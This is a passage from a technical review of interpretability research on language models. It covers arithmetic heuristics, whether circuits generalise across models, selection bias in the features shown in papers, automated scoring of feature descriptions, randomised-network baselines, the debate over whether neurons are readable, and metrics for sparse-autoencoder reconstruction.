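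Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave a different account of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. In Llama 3 8B, about 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later MLP layers were enough for each arithmetic operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

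The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of heuristic. Removing one type lowered accuracy on the problems it should help with by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. But they had defined the types themselves after looking at the neurons, and a neuron could qualify for a type with an overlap of little more than 60%.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that reads the circle with $T = 2$ responds to even numbers, so on its own it looks like a heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with wave-based formulas and kept about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues regarded wave features as one part of a more complicated mechanism. The two groups still disagree about whether the neurons carry out a single procedure or add up the results of many separate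 heuristics, and nobody has isolated the step that would settle this. The work on one-layer networks gave researchers a good idea of where to look, but they could not assume that a larger model would use the same algorithm.

Within one model family, findings look fairly stable across sizes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports the same broad pattern in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, where a shared circuit handles sums written as symbols, code or word problems. But even a single model may add in more than one way. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) found that the important connections in Gemma-2 2B depended on how many digits the two numbers had, and fell into about five groups. The number of groups depends on the chosen cut-off, but the model's accuracy also changed, sometimes by more than 20 percentage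 points, when the longer number came second instead of first.

The choice of models also limits these findings. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studies addition only in Llama, because GPT-2 and Qwen split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warned that models processing numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

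### Which findings should carry over?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding which other models a finding applies to. Researchers work with whatever models are available, which are not a representative sample of possible models. Trott proposes five ways that components of two models might correspond.

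| Correspondence | What the models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both have components that do the same job |
| Developmental | The components appear after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | They are at a similar depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They have a similar geometry in the weights or activations |

Two circuits must do the same job to count as the same circuit. Other similarities aren't required, but they strengthen the claim. Trott considers a mechanism more likely to generalise if its job concerns tokens rather than an abstract human concept and clearly helps the model predict text. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, meet both conditions.

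Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each model. The heads consistently appeared after about 2 billion training tokens, but the layer they appeared in varied. In larger models, they appeared slightly earlier in training and became stronger. Trott deliberately chose an easy case and measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output.

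By these criteria, deception is a poor candidate, because people define it in human terms rather than in tokens. A mechanism for it might still generalise, but the success with induction heads gives little reason to expect that. Automated tools that search every new model from scratch would make it less important to predict which mechanisms generalise. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to decide when two of the circuits found by these tools are alike.

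### What researchers have shown and what they have assumed

Methods have carried over best, since patching located important components in a 70-billion-parameter model. The same types of attention head also appear in models of different sizes, at least on simple tasks. No study covered here shows that a circuit found in a small model can reliably replace a search for circuits in a much larger one.

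It is still an assumption that the same holds for behaviour found only in large models. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do, and thought it "very possible" that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends. Lieberum and colleagues studied one such task in Chinchilla, choosing the letter of the right answer, and left open whether other models do it in the same way. After reviewing earlier work on reuse, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that "neither reuse nor failure should be presumed" in a new setting.

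## Are the features that get shown typical?

A sparse autoencoder can produce more than 100,000 features for one layer of a model, but a paper has room for perhaps a dozen, so researchers choose which to show. For each one, they read only some of the texts that activate it, usually those that activate it most. A person or a language model then describes the feature, and descriptions that score well are more likely to appear in the paper. Researchers may also steer the model with some features and report the most striking results. Each choice can be reasonable, but together they leave the reader unable to tell whether the features shown are typical.

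### Published pictures and random ones

Researchers who study image networks often illustrate a neuron with a picture that a program has optimised to activate it as strongly as possible. The cover image of a well-known 2017 article by Olah and others shows several such pictures, all easy to label. Casper compared them with random pictures from a public collection, OpenAI Microscope, for neurons in a deep layer of another network, Inception-v4. The random pictures were much harder to interpret, and Casper, who often works with such pictures, considered them typical.

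He judged a handful of pictures by eye, so the comparison can't show how much less clear the average neuron is. His broader worry was that a field that judges methods by their best examples will improve the best case and neglect the average and worst ones. (He admitted to putting his own rosiest examples in the first figure of his papers.)

He also cited an experiment in which people predicted a neuron's responses better from ordinary images that activate it than from optimised images. But ordinary images also have a selection problem, because someone has to decide where to look for them.

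### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. Each "neuron" was one of the 768 numbers in the final vector that represents a sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what songs mean, those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have confidently described the neuron in a way that failed on the other two.

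To see how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from a single dataset. The annotators didn't know whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
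| At random | 29 | 14% |

The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The result for random directions is more troubling, because they have no special role in the model but looked just as meaningful as its neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the study reports no confidence intervals. The samples are too small to show that neurons and random directions are equally likely to produce patterns, but both produced them far more often than random sentences did.

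Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion mainly to BERT placing similar sentences near one another, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The datasets occupy different regions, so a new dataset puts a different group of similar sentences at the far end. They did find directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common, but some of these trends held in only one dataset. They recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

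### How a program grades a description

Nobody can read 100,000 features by hand, so language models now do most of the describing and the checking. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used system that works as follows:

1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
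2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate a feature and ask it for a description.
3. Give a scoring model the description and a mixture of active and inactive passages, and see whether it can tell them apart.

In detection, the scoring model judges whether a passage activates the feature anywhere. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the scoring model judges whether those words fit the description. In simulation, an older method, the scoring model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is based on how well the predictions correlate with the real values.

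A common score for the yes-or-no tests is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of active passages accepted} + \text{share of inactive passages rejected})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

Suppose that an invented feature is active on 100 passages. The ten strongest are all about football, so the language model describes the feature as "football". Of all 100 passages, however, only 46 are about football, while 90 involve a contest of some kind, including elections and lawsuits. Among 100 inactive passages, 2 mention football and 20 mention a contest. If the scoring model applies each description correctly, the results are:

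| Active passages in the test | "Football" | "Contests" |
|---|---|---|
| The ten strongest | ½(1.00 + 0.98) = 0.99 | ½(1.00 + 0.80) = 0.90 |
| All 100 | ½(0.46 + 0.98) = 0.72 | ½(0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85 |

Testing only on strong activations makes both descriptions look better than they are and gives the worse one the higher score. A researcher who kept the higher-scoring description would report a narrow football feature that doesn't exist.

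Paulo and colleagues found the same trade-off in real features. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were concise and good for ruling out inactive passages, but didn't cover many weaker activations. Descriptions written from a wider range of examples covered more of the weaker activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful. The researchers therefore tested descriptions on ten passages from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, plus 100 inactive passages.

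Even this test is easier than one on ordinary text would be. They estimate that a feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of passages. If 2% of inactive passages mention the sport, "football" would correctly pick out at most 46 passages in a million and wrongly pick out about 20,000.

Scores for complete sets of features show what is typical. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored a description of every feature in two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each. The average detection score was 0.72. A quarter of the features scored above 0.8 and a quarter below 0.62, so many descriptions were only modestly better than guessing.

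Paulo and colleagues also printed descriptions of features active in a randomly chosen sentence, without selecting them for their scores. One feature responded to feminine pronouns and other signs of a female presence, and had a detection score of 0.95. Another scored 0.68, and its description began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which covers almost every noun in English.

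Some recent papers still test features mainly on strong activations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the sparse autoencoder, checks each description on 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an average for 100 features and shows the judging model their top-activating contexts. It chooses those features at random, but only from the ones that passed filters for activation and number of contexts. Such filters can sensibly remove features with too little data, but the average then describes only the features that passed.

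### When the score doesn't depend on the description

A high score should mean that the description helped. Chen (2026) checked this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using stored fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 small features from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. The site had cut most active passages so that the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

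Chen had to reconstruct where the marks had been, and this rule's advantage depends partly on that reconstruction. However, another rule, which only counted the marks, scored 0.969 without needing their exact positions. The language models probably weren't using the trick, since they rarely followed the mark's position in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Even so, a score on such a test isn't enough to show that a description is any good.

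Chen then cut passages at random points and ran a simulation test with both the right descriptions and shuffled ones. For one scoring model, the correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, so the descriptions did contain information.

Scores can also depend heavily on which passages happen to be sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, then repeated the scoring with different passages from the same collection of texts. Average scores were mostly stable. But under three of the four scoring methods, the ten or twenty highest-scoring features from one set of passages overlapped with those from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A figure showing a paper's ten most interpretable features may therefore mostly show features that happened to score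 well on the passages used.

### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Good interpretability scores may not depend on what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. In many settings, including the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores.

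Scores did fall to roughly chance when the researchers kept the trained model but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the random networks did well because each word always entered them as the same vector. Even random layers can preserve a recognisable trace of the word, which an autoencoder can turn into a feature. Many features in the random networks responded to a single word or fragment. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions", although its automatically generated description was about people or entities with authority over something.

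In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words, and some of these varied features also had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues concluded that average scores fail to show this difference, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. These features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for those of an ordinary autoencoder. They did as well as the ordinary features on a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says Parisians speak.

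That restriction was fairly loose. It required each feature to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A feature could meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its starting one, which left plenty of room for learning. Stricter versions did worse. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell from at least 0.72 to around 0.6. When they instead fixed the part of the autoencoder that decides which texts activate a feature, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Learning therefore does raise scores on the standard tests, but by much less than a high score might suggest.

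Reports of steering need similar controls. Paulo and colleagues note that strong enough steering can make a model produce nearly the same output whatever the prompt, which makes almost any feature's effect easy to describe. They compared features at equal strengths and found that those from a trained autoencoder had more interpretable effects than random ones. They also found features that scored poorly on input texts but had clear effects on output, including one that made the model use words about reputation. Choosing features by their description scores can therefore exclude useful ones, as well as make features seem more interpretable than they typically are.

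### Another run, another set of features

Even a random sample of features comes from one particular autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only their random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest match in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two features were similar enough in both what activated them and what they added to the reconstruction.

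In Pythia with 160 million parameters, 42% of features were shared between training runs of the autoencoder. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. The result depends on the autoencoder's design. An older type agreed more from run to run, and earlier researchers found over 90% agreement with smaller autoencoders for GPT-2.

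Shared features had better descriptions on average, but a good description did not guarantee that a feature would appear in both runs. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 but had no close match in the other run. Paulo and Belrose see such features as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, rather than a list of the concepts the model really uses. Researchers who display the Supreme Court feature can fairly claim that its direction responds to those citations, but they would need other evidence to call that direction one of the model's own units.

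### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 would give a positive result by chance.

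Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has problems similar to those in brain imaging, where samples were small and different teams reached different conclusions from the same data. To show the parallel, they gave film reviews to a BERT model with random parameters and found that a probe could predict whether a review was positive better than guessing.

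They propose comparing a result with the results of the same method on many randomised networks. If $B$ is the number of those networks, $T$ the score on the trained network and $T_b$ the score on randomised network $b$, the probability of doing this well by chance is estimated as

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all 20.

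Probes for a review's sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT model, but none passed the new control test. Probes for parts of speech passed in the middle layers. Probes for the location of places passed in the final layers of a Pythia model, even though its word vectors already contained some geographical information.

The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. The fish was not responding to the photographs at all, whereas a random network does respond to its input, and the average of its word vectors still reflects which words a review contains. A feature for "Stark" in such a network is real, but it would be a mistake to credit it to training. Méloux and colleagues also argue that several explanations may fit equally well, as with the XOR networks, and that correcting for the number of tests would not solve this deeper problem.

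### What good practice requires

Researchers who want to show what is typical should choose features at random before looking at them, and state any filters they apply before sampling. Heap and colleagues printed random samples of features with the texts that activated them, which takes little effort and lets readers judge for themselves. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 random features, leaving out only those that almost never activated.

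The texts need to be sampled too. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four bands of activation strength. A fair test also needs passages that weren't used to write the description, preferably from more than one dataset, and a second sample to check that the ranking holds.

A score then needs a baseline, which could be a randomised network, a restricted autoencoder, a shuffled description, or a rule that ignores the description, depending on the claim. Chen used the last two and preregistered several of the analyses. For a claim about what a feature does inside the model, the description should also predict the effect of changing that feature on new prompts.

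Most of the papers that take these precautions are about evaluation. The precautions are just as necessary in papers that introduce a new autoencoder or present a discovery, where researchers have more reason to show their best features.

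## Are large models easier to read than early work suggested?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought a network's own neurons were too muddled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they were wrong. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and had helped write *Zoom In*, the essay that showed the cat-and-car neuron. If he is right, researchers could do without the autoencoder, a second network whose features change from one training run to the next. He thinks small, early models made interpretability look harder than it is, whereas critics usually say that small models made it look easier.

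### Cats, cars and dogs

Two findings in the image network InceptionV1 did much to persuade researchers that networks use superposition. One was the cat-and-car neuron, and the other was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons to save space, and that later neurons would read it back out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard, then showed that neurons in small artificial networks can become polysemantic because the networks store extra features in superposition, and InceptionV1 seemed to be a real case of this.

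Cammarata now thinks he misread both findings. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, he says the first neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. On the second, he writes that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons, so the network wasn't using them to represent a car. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of none published by others.

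Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer. Superposition would attribute this to a shortage of neurons. Cammarata instead blames a design that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. So he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features meant to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. If the network became readable without gaining neurons, a shortage of them can't have been the whole problem.

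He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts rather than more unrelated ones. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks squeeze unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so the most.

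This is good evidence about why one image network was hard to read. When Cammarata retrained the original design, the deep layers came out messy again, which supports what earlier researchers reported. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. "Easily interpretable" is his own judgement after many months of looking at neurons, though he has put the retrained network online for others to browse.

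### What counts as one job?

Cammarata's best-known number concerns a language model, Qwen3-32B, and it counts poles rather than neurons. In many older networks, a neuron's activation is either zero or positive. Many current language models use a design called SwiGLU, in which the activation is a product of two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u, \qquad \text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Here $g$ (the "gate") and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream. The neuron adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is its own fixed vector. SiLU hardly changes large positive numbers and brings large negative ones close to zero. If $g = 3$, SiLU gives 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when $u = 2$ and −5.7 when $u = -2$. If $g = -3$, SiLU gives −0.14, so the activation is close to zero for both values of $u$.

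The two signs are the neuron's poles. The neuron adds $w$ to the stream at one pole and subtracts it at the other, and the two can happen on different kinds of text.

In preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons, because a neuron with one job at each pole counts as two successes even if the jobs are unrelated.

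The estimate also depends on whether weak activations are counted. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of what he saw was not an arbitrary mixture. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata would say each neuron has a single job with offshoots, but a stricter reader could count several jobs. He says no single score is very important, and that he kept a rough one because early readers of the essay felt lost without it.

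He thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity results from "recursive generalization". A neuron starts with one function and develops others from it during training, and these can lead to more. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so anyone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call the combination arbitrary. Superposition predicts no particular connection between the things that share a neuron, whereas recursive generalization predicts that each new function grew out of an earlier one.

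A patient reader can find a chain of small steps between almost any two things, so an explanation after the fact, such as the V shape in cats and cars, is less convincing than watching the steps occur during training. Cammarata says he has now done that, and that the idea holds in every case he has seen. The idea would be more convincing still if someone could predict a neuron's next offshoot.

His numbers are far from those of 2023. That year, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. But the old and new studies used different models, tools and standards, so the contrast doesn't show that neurons become readable as models grow. His retrained image networks were broadly readable at every size, which suggests that size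 isn't the reason. He credits newer designs and better tools.

### Can a description predict a neuron?

In November, his colleagues at Goodfire published more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Each MLP layer in such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

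The first test measured how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token in each layer, the researchers kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, set the rest to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. Keeping only 7.8% of the chosen experts' neurons raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that increase would mean giving the correct next token about 6% less probability on average.

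Neurons are hardest to describe when they are only weakly active, but an analyst can perhaps ignore those activations if the model barely uses them. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range.

Next, the researchers examined polysemanticity by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than by asking whether the texts that activate it resemble one another. They grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

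They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a second test, the model simulated the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron is strongly active. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, counting only damage that such a simulation could undo. Using the descriptions, a model could also write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

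Writing new text is the most impressive of these tests, because the description has to work on something nobody has seen. It still wouldn't expose a description that is too narrow. Someone who knew only that a neuron responds to Colorado could write a paragraph about Colorado and never learn that the neuron also responds to tornadoes. The 95% figure has a different weakness, which also affects tests of autoencoder features. Random text is easy to rule out, so a harder test would use passages that nearly fit the description.

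### What a neuron adds

A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the residual stream both on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about John the Evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic if you consider only the inputs that activate it, and an automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention the name.

This example comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They argue that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes as well as at what activates it. To read a contribution, they used the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that brings out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes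 how it works:

1. Nudge the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and record how the final layer moves in response.
2. Average the response over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix, $J_\ell$.
3. Multiply by $U$, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each word.

For a neuron with output vector $w$, the word scores are $U J_\ell w$. The signs of these scores reverse at the negative pole, which is how the John neuron adds the name by subtracting its vector.

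Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts, so the researchers describe facts as spread out but still readable.

The test checks only whether a neuron adds several concepts at once, so a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would pass. The finding still weakens the view that an analyst has to separate several meanings every time a neuron is active. A lens that translates vectors into words could also have trouble with information that has no natural word, such as the position signal that the S-inhibition heads send in the IOI circuit.

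Perfectly readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the need for compression is much greater in the stream. With four neurons per dimension in each MLP layer, a 40-layer model has about 160 neurons for every dimension of the stream, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, but researchers who study directions in the stream would still need a way to separate features.

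### The objections

Potts was among the first to object, although a year earlier he had defended the field against the charge that models are too complex to explain. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that he considered the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and he thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

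These reactions date from October, before the two November studies. "Hunch" is no longer a fair description of the claim that many neurons are readable. The other half of Potts's objection still stands, since neither study explains a complicated behaviour from beginning to end. Cammarata himself conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. (The public picture has commercial consequences too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that its chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.)

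The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, this share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed was still about twenty times as high.

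| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether large models are "sparser" therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons or the count. The share is the natural measure of how selective a model is, but an analyst has to read the neurons, and there are more of them to read in a large model.

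The 7.8% also depends partly on what Tigges and colleagues counted. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them, and when an ordinary clustering program grouped the same tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

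None of this tests the 90% figure. The 23-model study counts how many neurons a model needs, not whether anyone can read them, so its measurements don't fully support its title. The group plans a separate study of Cammarata's estimate.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), an anonymous forum post, raises a different problem, the choice of texts. People want interpretability for situations in which a model does something unexpected, the post points out. A neuron may look simple on familiar text but behave differently on an attempt to bypass the model's safety training, on gibberish, or on a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in BERT, even on ordinary text. The post also notes that nobody outside AI companies knows whether the methods would work on closed models with unpublished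 designs.

### From a readable neuron to an explained behaviour

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles whose function a person can name. Hilton's is a judgement about how much of a model's workings anyone understands, and knowing those functions is only part of that.

Researchers had simple formulas for most of the neurons in a network that does modular addition, but they still disagreed for years about how the network combines them. They are in a similar position with arithmetic in language models.

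This is harder in a large model because there are so many neurons. If 286,000 of them matter for one token, they form about 41 billion pairs, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens. Explaining a single behaviour might require only a small subset of these neurons, and researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, had already shown in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. But someone still has to find the right subset and show how its neurons work together. Earlier circuit research faced the same problem with less convenient units.

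Knowing what a vector means is also not enough to predict what it will do. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave like this, so they may be unusual. Still, a neuron also adds a fixed vector at varying strengths, alongside thousands of other neurons.

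Suppose a model praises a bad business plan. An analyst finds one active neuron for "mistake" and another for "praise", and describes both correctly. The model may have noticed the mistake and praised the plan anyway, or the "mistake" neuron may have been responding to a mistake the plan itself mentions. To tell which happened, the analyst has to trace what the "mistake" neuron influenced and predict how the answer would change without it.

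The forum post proposes that such explanations should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Gao and colleagues came close to meeting this standard with their bracket circuit in a small sparse model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) begins to test neurons on practical work, including the search for hidden behaviours in open-weight models.

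## How much do these methods leave unexplained?

The features of a sparse autoencoder would not add up to the model's activations even if every feature had an accurate description. The size of the remainder depends heavily on how researchers measure it. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 preserved 98.2% of the model's performance by one measure, but by another it reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

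### Three measures

The most direct measure compares the activations themselves. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the autoencoder's copy and $\bar h$ the average activation, then

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 100%, and a copy that always equals the average scores 0%. Two errors of the same size count equally, even if one is in something the model relies on and the other is in something it never uses.

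Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions instead. The researcher overwrites the activations with the copies, lets the rest of the model run, and records its loss. They then repeat this with zeros in place of the copies, and calculate

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.4 with the copies and 10 with zeros. The score is (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0), or 95%. But a rise of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about a third less probability on average, and a much smaller model may have a loss of 2.4. In the Pythia family, the losses of the 410-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models differ by only about 0.3.

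The score is so high because replacing the residual stream with zeros raises the loss so much that almost any copy looks good by comparison. If the ablated loss had been 5 instead of 10, the same copies would have scored 87%.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a third measure, the computing power needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model that runs on copies. This gives the loss a meaningful scale, but it requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of computing power. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, but few outside researchers have one for the models they study.

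Loss recovered is still a common metric, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the version with zeros. Recent scores are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish one autoencoder from another. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of autoencoder recovered 99.5% of the loss after training on 5 million tokens and 99.7% after 500 million. These autoencoders also used more than 1,700 features per token, though the method is meant to explain each activation with only a few.

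### GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

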